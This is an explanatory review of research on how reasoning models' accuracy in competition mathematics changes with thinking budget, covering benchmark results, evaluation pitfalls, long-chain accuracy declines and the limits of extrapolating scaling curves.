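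The same models' scores differed much more on harder contest problems. In August 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues built a set called Apex from 12 contest problems that four leading models had failed on every attempt. Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on Apex 2025* (2026), a collection of published results, lists scores for several models that were practically tied on the AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 and 2025 (Vals AI) | Apex (Wizwand) |
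|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.7% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.3% | 40.6% |

GPT-5.5 scored 80.2% on Apex, and STAR-PólyaMath, a system that uses GPT-5.5 for all its parts, scored 93.8%. GPT-5.5 could evidently do better with its work organised differently. That would have been hard to see from an AIME score of 97%, which is already close to the maximum.

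Apex is also becoming saturated, and the best score on Apex Shortlist, a companion set of 48 slightly easier problems, is 94%. Dekoninck and colleagues have replaced all their contest sets with questions from new research papers. On the October 2026 edition of ArXivMath, which requires a final answer, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.4%, Claude Opus 5.5 79.8% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45.7%. On ArXivLean, which requires a proof that a computer can check, the best score in September was 47.2%, by Opus 5.5. These sets distinguish between models, but Dekoninck and colleagues don't vary the thinking budget in their main results, so those results don't show how much each model would gain from more thinking.

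### Token limits and faulty set-ups

Oladri and colleagues' AIME results show why evaluators should count the attempts that reach a token limit. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 on 200 problems from past exams, limiting each attempt to 10,000 tokens. The model finished 56.5% of its attempts and got 96.5% of those right. The other 43.5% reached the limit, and only 11.5% of those were right. On the 2025 exam, the model scored 36.7%, getting all 11 of the problems it finished right and none of the other 19.

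The paper interprets the unfinished attempts as chains that would never have ended. That is probably true of some, since earlier work it cites found that models trained to imitate R1 loop much more than R1 itself. But 10,000 tokens is a low limit for the AIME, where two other small models averaged about 18,000. A run with a limit of 40,000 would show how many chains were looping and how many just needed more tokens.

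Limits can also come from the software around a model. When Dekoninck and colleagues first tested Claude Opus 4.6, it was nearly perfect on the 2026 AIME but did poorly on Apex Shortlist, where it often hit the 128,000-token maximum. Turning on an outdated setting fixed most of the problem. GLM models failed on hard problems because a server between the models and the evaluators cut the connection after several minutes without output. An evaluator who didn't check the logs could easily have mistaken either fault for a plateau.

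Some early hosting services for the gpt-oss models ignored the effort setting and always ran them at medium. A plot of accuracy at low, medium and high effort on such a service would have been flat, whereas OpenAI's own curves for the same models rise steeply.

### Stopping early and passing the trained length

When a model stops by itself before reaching its token limit, accuracy plotted against tokens allowed levels off, while the points on a plot of tokens used bunch together. The stopping point can depend on the prompt. Dekoninck and colleagues found that the phrase "think step by step" made Gemini 3 Flash end its reasoning too soon. The model failed some fairly easy problems while solving harder ones, and its accuracy rose significantly once they removed the phrase.

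To learn whether a model that stops early would benefit from more thinking, a researcher has to raise the effort setting or force the model to continue. Forcing three small models to continue raised accuracy by only about one point on average, so a plateau caused by early stopping may remain even when the model keeps thinking.

The trained length matters because a model gets little practice beyond it. A model whose training chains rarely passed 16,000 tokens has seen few examples of what to do at 40,000, such as dropping a failed approach or using a result from 30,000 tokens earlier, and may repeat itself instead. The copies of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4k budget did far worse than the original at a 64k limit, so training clearly can matter. But those copies may also have learned to stop sooner. To separate the two causes, a researcher would have to compare copies trained at several lengths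 and make them all write equally long chains.

### Problems beyond the model

A model may be able to solve a problem that it fails at every budget on a curve. Epoch AI looked at contest problems somewhat harder than those on which public models score above 95%. GPT-5 solved more than 67% of them, and Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to reliability. If so, repeated attempts should solve problems that a single attempt misses.

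*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) tested repeated attempts on the 2025 AIME. All nine models solved more problems when one correct answer in five attempts was enough. GPT-4o's score on this measure rose in a straight line on a log scale up to 256 attempts. But extra attempts brought it no significant improvement on a hard set of travelling salesman problems, where the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Failure to improve over many attempts is much better evidence that problems are beyond a model than a flat curve of single attempts.

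Models may fail a problem repeatedly even if they can sometimes solve it. Apex includes only problems that four models failed four times each, but if every attempt had a 5% chance of success, a problem would still have a 44% chance of going unsolved in all 16. Flawed questions can also cause failures, since more thinking won't lead a model to the expected answer if the answer key is wrong. At a late stage, Apex had 24 problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues removed half of them after finding flaws.

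### A plateau across many models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for plateaus across many models, using Artificial Analysis's results on the 2025 AIME and three other benchmarks. The analysis is part of a debate on whether governments could control AI by limiting training compute, which would work less well if developers could compensate with longer thinking.

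Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into eight bands by tokens used, evenly spaced on a log scale, and averaged the ten highest scores in each band, then repeated this for models released in each half-year. In every period, scores stopped rising past some number of tokens. On the AIME, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens fell over time, while the other benchmarks had no consistent trend. The highest-scoring run generally used more tokens in later periods.

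These lines connect results from different models, so they don't show how a single model's accuracy changes as it gets more time. Suppose one model scores 90% with 5,000 tokens per problem and a weaker one scores 80% with 40,000. The line between them falls, even if both models would improve with a larger budget. The analysis includes single-model lines only for the two gpt-oss models, and those mostly rise with effort.

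Averaging the top ten runs also favours bands with more runs. If scores were spread evenly between 50% and 100% in every band, the top ten would average about 97% in a band with 100 runs, but 75% in a band with only ten. If few models use very long chains, the right end of the line could drop for this reason alone. Ruiloba Portilla names sparse data as the main limitation.

The AIME slope has probably fallen in large part because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the shortest chains in one period score 40%, accuracy can rise by at most 60 points over the next hundredfold increase in budget, or 30 points per tenfold increase. Once the shortest chains score 85%, it can rise by at most 7.5 points per tenfold increase. The growth in tokens at peak accuracy is consistent with developers training models on longer chains, but it depends on the single best run in each period. Among models that score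 95% to 98%, which run is best can be a matter of chance.

### What changed after Microsoft's 2025 study

Balachandran and colleagues compared models' accuracy on the 2025 AIME, then new, with their accuracy on 933 problems from 1983 to 2024. The reasoning models' accuracy was 7% to 30% lower on the new exam, with o1 dropping least. Llama 3.1 405B, which doesn't produce long chains of thought, fell from 40% to 1%. They took this as a sign that existing methods overfit to familiar problems, though the exams may also differ in difficulty.

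The accuracy of Oladri and colleagues' small model fell similarly, from 58.5% on old problems to 36.7% on the 2025 exam. Nearly all of that drop came from unfinished attempts, as the share it finished fell from 62.0% to 36.7%. They argue that this counts against memorisation, but a model may well finish a familiar problem sooner, so memorisation could raise both accuracy and the share of attempts finished on old problems. Newer models don't necessarily do worse on a new exam. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the 2026 AIME, scored nearly 100% on it.

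Balachandran and colleagues also reported that R1 used about ten times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 2025 AIME and was slightly less accurate, though elsewhere in the study they put the ratio at five or more. On the 2024 and 2025 exams together, however, Vals AI found that R1 scored 74.0% with about 10,000 tokens per problem, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44.6% with 26,500. The two evaluations used only partly the same exams, but that can't plausibly explain such a large reversal. The evaluators probably configured Claude's thinking or counted its tokens differently, so the tenfold ratio is weak evidence about either model.

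Later models score much higher with the same number of tokens. In Vals AI's table, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 10,700 tokens per problem, close to R1's figure, and scored 24 points higher. But across models, higher spending doesn't reliably bring higher accuracy. On MathArena's research questions, Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that GPT-6.1 Sol averages 80.6% at $1.07 per problem, while Gemini 4 Argon averages 62.1% at $11.49.

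## When longer reasoning goes with lower accuracy

In some studies, accuracy falls as reasoning chains get longer. Longer reasoning may cause errors, as when a model abandons a right answer. But attempts that go wrong may also tend to run long, in which case cutting them short would save money without making them right. Researchers have to change the length of the chains to distinguish these explanations, but several studies that reported a decline only sorted finished answers by length.

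### Opposite slopes for o3-mini

Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, tested two small OpenAI reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini, on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Within each model and effort setting, answers with longer reasoning chains were less accurate. After controlling for subject and four levels of difficulty, they found that each extra 1,000 tokens was associated with a drop in accuracy of 3.16 points for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

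Yet o3-mini was about 4 points more accurate at high effort than at medium, and used at least twice as many tokens. In OpenAI's own results, o3-mini's accuracy on the 2024 AIME also rises with effort, to 83.6% at high effort.

Accuracy can fall with chain length within each effort setting and still rise from one setting to the next. This could happen if 60% of a model's attempts start well and 40% start badly, and higher effort doubles the length of every chain and makes every attempt slightly more likely to succeed.

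| Attempts | Tokens, medium effort | Accuracy, medium effort | Tokens, high effort | Accuracy, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start (60%) | 6,000 | 90% | 12,000 | 94% |
| Bad start (40%) | 14,000 | 30% | 28,000 | 34% |
| All | 9,200 | 66% | 18,400 | 70% |

In this example, extra thinking helps every attempt, but among medium-effort attempts, accuracy falls by 7.5 points for each additional 1,000 tokens of length. At high effort the decline is half as steep, because the same gap in accuracy spans twice as many tokens. Ballon and colleagues give a similar explanation for o3-mini's gentler slope at high effort.

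The phrase "thinks harder, not longer" in the paper's subtitle refers to o3-mini at medium effort beating o1-mini with chains of about the same length. It doesn't mean that o3-mini would do better with shorter chains. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason more on problems they can't solve, or that long chains may carry more risk of error. Their regression can't distinguish between these explanations, because problems within one of its four difficulty levels can still differ a lot in difficulty.

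### Long and short attempts at the same problem

Accuracy can fall steeply with length when different problems are pooled. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorts answers to MATH-500 problems into ten equal groups by length. R1's accuracy peaks at 93.3% in the third and fourth groups and drops to 44.4% in the longest. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 drops from 91.1% to 24.4%. The percentages fit groups of 45 answers, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the drops are too large to be chance. But the longest group presumably contains many of the hardest problems. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy hardly changes, at 84.4% in its longest group, so length doesn't predict errors in every model.

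Comparing answers to the same problem controls for difficulty. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. (A different Zeng and colleagues compared token limits on the 2025 AIME.) They tested R1, three smaller models trained to imitate it, and two other open models, QwQ and LIMO. Their AIME set had 90 problems from 2022 to 2024.

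The longest answers were about twice as long as the shortest, but their accuracy differed much less. Accuracy didn't consistently improve with length, and on harder tests such as the AIME it sometimes fell. When a model answered the same question both correctly and incorrectly, its correct answers were shorter on average, for every model and every test. This difference in length was larger for QwQ and the smallest R1 imitator, with 1.5 billion parameters, than for R1.

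*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a similar result for R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss on the 2024 AIME. Within each problem, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* places the peak near or slightly below the average length of a question's correct answers. The peak falls there partly because the method measures every length relative to that average. If a question has only two or three correct answers, they will always lie close to their average, while the wrong answers can lie anywhere.

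An early mistake could explain why wrong answers run long. *Re²* (2026), which draws on 128 answers per problem, attributes long answers mainly to a wrong approach or to overanalysing the question's assumptions near the start. When the model had to continue from a partial chain, its accuracy fell further below that of a fresh start as the partial chain got longer. Some of this drop is nearly inevitable, because a longer piece of a failed attempt contains more of the faulty reasoning. Still, the experiment shows that a model often can't recover from a bad start by writing more. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a single chain includes no alternative attempts, so the model has to correct an early misconception within that chain.

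### Keeping only the short attempts

Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers from s1-32B for each AIME problem until one was under a token limit, and repeated this for limits of 3,500, 4,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. Accuracy was higher at the tighter limits, though the limits affected only which answers were selected. At the 3,500-token limit, the model needed an average of 655 tries per problem.

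They didn't shorten any chain. Every answer they kept had reached its own natural end, and every problem stayed in the test at every limit. What changed was which attempts counted. For one problem with $m$ attempts, let $c_j$ be 1 if attempt $j$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $T_j$ be its length. With a limit of $L$ tokens, resampling estimates

$$\frac{\sum_j c_j \, \mathbf{1}(T_j \le L)}{\sum_j \mathbf{1}(T_j \le L)}$$

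A hard cap that fails unfinished attempts counts the same right answers but divides by all $m$ attempts.

In the o3-mini example, only the medium-effort attempts with a good start fit within a limit of 10,000 tokens. At that limit, resampling gives 90% accuracy and the hard cap gives 54%. At 20,000 tokens, every attempt fits and both methods give 66%. Raising the limit therefore lowers accuracy under resampling and raises it under the hard cap, even though the attempts are the same.

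Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that short attempts are usually on the right track from the start. In one problem they examined, the model went straight to the right approach and solved it under a 4,000-token limit, but backtracked a lot and failed to solve it under an 8,000-token limit.

If short answers are more likely to be right, picking the shorter of two should raise accuracy. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues tested this on their 90 AIME problems. The first column shows the accuracy of a majority vote between two answers, which is effectively the accuracy of a single attempt because voting between two answers is no better than picking one at random.

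| Model | Vote of 2 | Shorter of 2 | Shortest of 16 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B | 59.8% | 62.2% | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 58.9% | 60.4% | 62.0% | 71.8% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 24.0% | 27.6% | 26.2% | 40.0% |
| QwQ | 41.8% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| LIMO | 56.7% | 60.9% | 62.2% | 68.9% |

Picking the shorter answer raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points for four of the five models. Picking the shortest of 16 added little more, so very short answers weren't much better than fairly short ones. Taking a vote among 16 answers was far more accurate than either method.

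They also combined the two ideas by dividing each answer's votes by the logarithm of its average length. This changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +2.2 points compared with an ordinary vote, or at most two problems out of 90. The effect is small because the logarithm changes slowly with length. An answer with an average length of 8,000 tokens scores about 8% more per vote than one with 16,000. In a vote of 16, that is enough to break a tie but not to overcome a one-vote lead.

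### Forcing chains far past their natural end

Selection can't explain a fall in accuracy when researchers make a model think longer on every problem. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly inserted "Wait" into the reasoning chains of three models trained to imitate R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its natural chains, which averaged 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980.

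The test has about 1,300 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly one point. Both the rise and the fall are too large to be noise. But the lowest score came from reasoning chains about 41 times their natural length, on problems the model could usually solve in a few hundred tokens.

The pattern was weaker on MATH-500. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points when the average chain grew from its natural length of 2,657 tokens to 4,983, which is within the noise for 500 questions. At 16,109 tokens, six times the natural length, accuracy was 78.3%, about 5 points lower than at the natural length.

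Ghosal and colleagues give their 2024 AIME results only as plots, which show the accuracy of all three models rising at first and then gradually declining. The rise is probably small, since Ringel and colleagues measured an average gain of only about one point in the same three models.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from cutting the chain off before the model finishes. In one set-up, Ghosal and colleagues extended every chain to an exact token count and then cut it off. With 256 tokens, the model correctly simplified √242 to 11√2. With 2,048 tokens, it was cut off while factoring 242 again, just after writing "242 = 2 *", and it answered 2. But accuracy also fell when they only inserted "Wait" and let the model finish. On a question about the profit from renovating a house, the model had the right answer, $70,000, after about 5,000 tokens but answered −$10,000 after 12,000.

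Zeng, Cheng and colleagues made models continue reasoning for 40 more rounds on AIME problems. Accuracy declined steadily for QwQ and the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. For LIMO and the R1-distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it improved at first and then fluctuated. Size can't be the whole explanation, since QwQ also has 32 billion parameters. QwQ changed its answers much more readily than the R1-distilled model of the same size, keeping only 32% of its wrong answers when made to continue, compared with 72%. In every model, answers went from wrong to right in fewer than 10% of cases.

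A simple calculation shows why forced revision can do more damage on an easy test. Suppose each round turns a wrong answer right with probability $p$ and a right answer wrong with probability $q$. If accuracy is $A$, one round changes it by

$$\Delta A = p(1 - A) - qA$$

Longer reasoning raises accuracy only if $p/q$ is greater than $A/(1-A)$, where $A$ is the accuracy before the extra reasoning, $p$ is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, and $q$ is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong. This threshold rises with accuracy because the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose. It is 0.43 at 30% accuracy and 4.6 at 82.2%.

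If $p$ and $q$ never changed and were the same for every problem, accuracy would move steadily toward $p/(p+q)$, so it could not rise and then fall as it did on GSM8K. The first few insertions probably fixed the errors that were easy to find, leaving little for later insertions to correct.

### Are the early gains an illusion?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains come from randomness and not from better reasoning. In their model, an answer is a number drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu_\pi$ and variance $\sigma_\pi^2$. The reward for an answer follows another bell curve, centred on the best answer $\mu_r$ with variance $\sigma_r^2$. Write $d$ for the distance between $\mu_r$ and $\mu_\pi$, and $S$ for the sum of the two variances. The average reward is then

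$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2S)}}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}$$

They propose that each "Wait" increases $\sigma_\pi^2$, the spread of the answers, and with it $S$. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{2S} + \frac{d^2}{2S^2} = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad S = d^2$$

The reward therefore peaks when $\sigma_\pi^2 = d^2 - \sigma_r^2$. With $d = 3$ and $\sigma_r = 1$, the reward is 0.030 when the answers have a standard deviation of 1, peaks at 0.081 when it is 2.8, and falls to 0.038 when it is 10. Increasing the spread at first moves some answers into the region of high reward, but increasing it further scatters most of them outside that region. If the typical answer is within $\sigma_r$ of the best one, any extra spread lowers the reward.

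This shows that randomness alone can produce a rise and a fall, but only under a reward that gives credit for near misses. A mathematics test gives none. Suppose more thinking replaces a share $\epsilon$ of a model's answers with random picks from $m$ candidates, one of which is right. Accuracy goes from $a$ to

$$(1-\epsilon)\,a + \frac{\epsilon}{m}$$

This is an improvement only if $a$ is less than $1/m$. A model that starts at 82.2% would get worse even when choosing at random between two candidates. To reach 87.3%, it had to turn at least 29% of its wrong answers into right ones. Random changes could do that only if they affected none of the right answers and if, on the questions the model had missed, the correct answer was one of about three equally likely candidates. The extra text must have favoured right answers over wrong ones, so I think "illusion" is the wrong word for that gain.

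Part of the gain may be better formatting and not better mathematics, though, as in Ringel and colleagues' GSM8K tests.

Ghosal and colleagues support their account with measurements of entropy, which is zero when a model always gives the same answer and grows as its answers become more varied. On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, and then to 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. An average entropy of 3.0 is hard to reconcile with that accuracy, because the 21.7% of answers that were wrong would have to be spread over more than 1,000 different values per question, even if the unit is bits. The measure probably treats different wordings of the same answer as different answers, in which case it is a poor measure of how uncertain the model was.

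With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question, repeatedly inserting "Wait" lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 12 points, while spending the same tokens on many separate short chains and taking a majority vote raised it by 10 points. These results support their practical advice to use many short chains, whether or not their theory is correct.

### The April 2026 budget sweep

*When More Thinking Hurts* is the most detailed attempt to find a drop in accuracy at larger thinking budgets on the AIME. It tests s1-32B and R1-32B, an R1 imitator of the same size, on 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens in steps of 500.

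| Budget in tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2K | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4K | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 6K | 50.2% | 44.5% |
| 8K | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12K | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16K | 54.9% | 45.8% |

Both models' accuracy peaks at 12K. Beyond that, it falls by 0.9 points for R1-32B (about half a problem) and 1.8 points for s1-32B (about one problem).

The sweep used budget forcing at temperature zero, so each score should correspond to a whole number of problems out of 60, but none of the 14 scores does. The paper gives a 95% interval of −1.4 to −0.4 points for R1-32B's decline, which is far too narrow for a test of this size. Even if only one problem had changed, from right to wrong, resampling the 60 problems would give a standard error of 1.7 points.

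The paper also counts how often R1-32B's answer changed between one budget and the next. From 12K tokens onward, it lists 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right. A net loss of 55 right answers on a 60-problem test would lower accuracy by 92 points. The paper also lists 94 changes from 16K onward, where there should be none because 16K is the largest budget tested. These counts can't come from the same experiment as the accuracies, so they can't be used as evidence that R1-32B began to lose more right answers than it gained.

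The researchers read 80 cases in which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one. They judged that in 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. In 16 others, it tried a second method and made an error. This is better evidence that models do abandon right answers, but it doesn't show how often they do so or whether they abandon more right answers than they correct wrong ones.

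The paper's check on unforced chains also has problems. It sorts 560 answers by natural length, and accuracy falls from 71.9% for those under 4,000 tokens to 44.7% for those over 12,000. Overall accuracy is only about 55%, although 500 of the 560 questions come from MATH-500, on which Muennighoff and colleagues list 94.3% for the same kind of model trained to imitate R1. The grading or the sample must differ, which weakens the paper's claim that accuracy declines with length in the same way for natural and forced chains.

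Even with clean data, a peak at 12K would be hard to interpret. Budget forcing makes every chain the same length, so a 12K budget extends a chain that would have stopped at 4,000 tokens and cuts off one that needed 20,000. A larger budget helps the second problem and may hurt the first. The peak is where those effects balance, and it would move if the exam had more easy problems. On MATH-500, the best budget in the paper was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems and 7,500 for the hardest.

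### Right answers abandoned in natural chains

Models also sometimes abandon correct answers when they aren't forced to keep reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) checks at successive points in a chain whether an answer based on the reasoning so far would be correct. Some chains would give a correct answer partway through but end with a wrong one. Accuracy still improves with more computation, but it stays below what the model would achieve by stopping each chain at its first correct answer.

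That gap overstates the harm, because stopping at the right moment requires an answer key. Suppose a model has an even chance of giving a right or a wrong answer at each of four checkpoints, independently of the others. It has a 94% chance of being right at least once and a 50% chance of being right at the end, even though its accuracy never declined. Measuring harm would require comparing the final answers with those at a point chosen without the key.

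### Tasks built to provoke a downturn

Gema and colleagues looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes strong models perform worse. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and R1. All were at or near the top in 2025, but newer models have since overtaken them.

The clearest declines came from trivial counting questions padded with irrelevant material. A question might state that you have an apple and an orange, add several sentences about probabilities, and then ask how many fruits you have. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. When the irrelevant material was Python code, its accuracy fell to about 80%.

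Opus 4 got worse when Gema and colleagues asked for more thinking, so selection can't be the only cause. But the wording of their request may have contributed, because phrases such as "think harder" could suggest that a trivial question contains a trick. At higher effort settings, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the questions padded with numbers and improved on those padded with code.

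Some questions imitated famous puzzles. One described a room in which two people have a 50.7% chance of sharing a birthday and asked how many rooms there are. Opus 4 and R1 again did worse with more reasoning, and their reasoning often began by matching the question to the famous puzzle and trying the usual solution.

In another task, the models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With little reasoning, Opus 4 relied mainly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more, it gave greater weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

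The last task was a set of logic puzzles that involve matching people with their properties from a list of clues. When Gema and colleagues let the models choose how long to reason, longer answers were less accurate for Opus 4, o3 and R1. When they varied the requested budget, the results were mixed, and accuracy for Opus 4 rose, fell and then recovered. The longest chains contained a lot of guessing and second-guessing. Much of the decline at natural lengths could therefore be a selection effect, in which models reason longer on puzzles they are already struggling to solve.

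Gema and colleagues found no such decline on MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC, four standard arithmetic tests. GSM-IC adds irrelevant sentences to grade-school problems, so distraction alone isn't enough to cause a decline. On GSM8K, however, Ghosal and colleagues measured a 17-point fall. Gema and colleagues asked for more thinking but let the models decide when to stop, whereas Ghosal and colleagues made much smaller models keep writing for thousands of tokens after they had finished. Forcing the models to continue is therefore the best explanation for the fall on GSM8K, though their small size may have made it worse.

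### Higher effort settings in newer models

A model's own effort settings are a fairer test of whether users should worry about too much thinking, because the developer trained the model to work at each of them. But small differences between settings are hard to measure on the AIME. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports five runs of Claude Sonnet 5 on each problem of the 2026 AIME with effort set to high, and five with the setting left out, which defaults to high. Although the effort was the same, the model scored 92.7% in the first case and 91.3% in the second, with a 95% interval for the difference of −2.7 to +4.7 points. A study of this size could easily miss a real decline of two or three points.

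Higher effort lowers some models' scores on tasks other than competition mathematics. *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images. Raising effort from low to high lifted OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0% on 200 questions, but lowered a Gemini model from 15.5% to 8.0%. The Gemini model answered 15 fewer questions correctly, a drop of a little more than two standard errors if the questions are independent. *CaveBench* suggests that more effort can make a model attend to more details in an image without necessarily interpreting them correctly.

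*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks that tested initiative, all of which Kimi could solve alone at either setting, its pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens but made 54 tool calls per run, compared with 89 at the default. The drop may be due more to Kimi acting less than to the length of its reasoning. Sun and colleagues likewise found that higher effort changes how agents approach a task, not just how long they deliberate.

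On the AIME, strong models haven't shown a comparable decline under their own effort settings. The scores of o3-mini and both gpt-oss models rise from low to medium to high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at higher effort only when its prompt also limited it to 2,048 tokens of thinking.

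## Whether curves measured in minutes predict results after hours

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 15,000 tokens in five minutes and 900,000 in five hours. That 60-fold increase is only 1.8 decades (powers of ten) on a logarithmic axis. DeepSeek's first curve covered at least two decades, so extrapolating it by another 1.8 can look like a modest step.

Models can use thinking budgets of hours. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind earned gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours. But a result at a single budget can't show how much the extra hours improved the score.

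### The argument for extending the line

Anyone who extends a measured line from minutes to hours relies on four premises:

- Accuracy rises log-linearly over the budgets tested.
- The model keeps improving after its chain of thought passes the trained length, meaning the longest chains that made up a real share of its training.
- The problems the model hasn't solved are like the ones it has, and only need more work.
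- The system stays the same, including the model, its tools and the scoring rule.

If all four hold, accuracy at a larger budget $B$ is

$$A(B) = A_2 + b \log_{10}(B / B_2)$$

where $A_2$ is the accuracy at the largest tested budget $B_2$, and $b$ is the gain per decade.

Suppose a model takes a contest somewhat harder than the AIME. It solves 10% of the problems with 1,500 tokens, or 30 seconds of thought, and 30% with 15,000 tokens, or five minutes. If each tenfold increase in thinking time keeps adding 20 percentage points, the model will solve 66% after five hours. The table shows how that figure changes when one premise fails and the other three hold.

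| What happens beyond five minutes | Accuracy after five hours |
|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 66% |
| The line is really part of an S-curve | 79% |
| Gains stop at a trained length of 32,000 tokens | 37% |
| The model can't solve 45% of the problems at any budget | 55% |
| The long run also gets Python, worth 10 points | 76% |

The two measured scores are the same in every row, so they can't tell a forecaster which row to believe.

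The S-curve results when the problems' token thresholds follow a bell-shaped distribution. It gives a higher figure than the line because both measured scores lie on its lower half, where it is still getting steeper. On an easier contest, the line gives the higher figure. If a model rose from 50% to 70% over the same tenfold increase in tokens, the line would reach an impossible 106%, while the S-curve would reach 93%.

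With a trained length of 32,000 tokens, the model's accuracy improves for about 11 minutes and then stays flat for almost five hours. If the model can't solve 45% of the problems, its accuracy follows the trend line for about an hour and a half and then levels off at 55%. Of the 46 points of improvement, 10 come from using Python rather than from longer thinking.

Even when every premise holds, noise in the measured scores also makes the projection uncertain. The projection is 2.8 times the five-minute score minus 1.8 times the lower score, so a one-point error at five minutes becomes a 2.8-point error at five hours. With 30 problems, 16 attempts at each, and chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the projection's 95% interval is about ±12 points. This interval covers only random variation between attempts at the same problems.

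### Open models between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens

The premise about trained length is the easiest to test, because researchers can give a model more tokens than it had in training. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ten open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the 2025 AIME, with 16 attempts at each problem. They set a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which they put at 1.5 to 2 times the models' training budgets. Accuracy generally rose up to 16,000 tokens and then hardly changed. They concluded that most existing reasoning models don't extrapolate well.

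This test simulated smaller budgets by cutting finished responses short, so the flat stretch means only that few correct answers appeared between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Raising the limit alone didn't raise accuracy, but the test doesn't show whether the models stopped early or kept thinking without benefit.

Setlur and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to make better use of long chains. It practised on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then on medium and hard ones with a limit of 16,000. They tested the result, e3-1.7B, with up to 32,000 tokens, and its accuracy kept rising past the training limit. (The paper puts the extrapolation at twice the training budget, while the conference abstract for *e3* gives 2.5 times.)

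| Test | Qwen3-1.7B | e3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 35.5% | 43.8% |
| AIME 2025, any of 32 attempts right | 65.2% | 67.2% |
| HMMT 2025, one attempt | 22.2% | 24.7% |

The gain of 8.3 points on the AIME may not all be extrapolation, because the extra training could also have improved the model at budgets it had practised with. With 32 attempts, the gap between it and the original model shrinks to 2 points, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the original model could already solve sometimes.

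### Why checking matters for long chains

Setlur and colleagues attribute the longer useful range to in-context exploration, in which the model tries an approach, checks the result and tries something else within one chain. In their simplest version, the guesses are independent and the model always recognises a right answer, so its chance of success grows as it would with repeated attempts under any-correct scoring. If each guess is right 20% of the time, the model succeeds 67% of the time with five guesses and 89% with ten. Without any ability to check, it could not tell which guess was right, and its accuracy would stay at 20% however long it continued.

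They tested this idea on two tasks with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that doesn't normally write long chains. One was Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The right combination is hard to find but takes only one calculation to check. Models trained with budgets of roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving at budgets 8 to 16 times as large.

The other task was multiplying two five-digit numbers, where checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. A 16-fold increase in budget raised accuracy by at most 2 points. But when Setlur and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples that included checks of intermediate steps, larger budgets improved accuracy on this task too.

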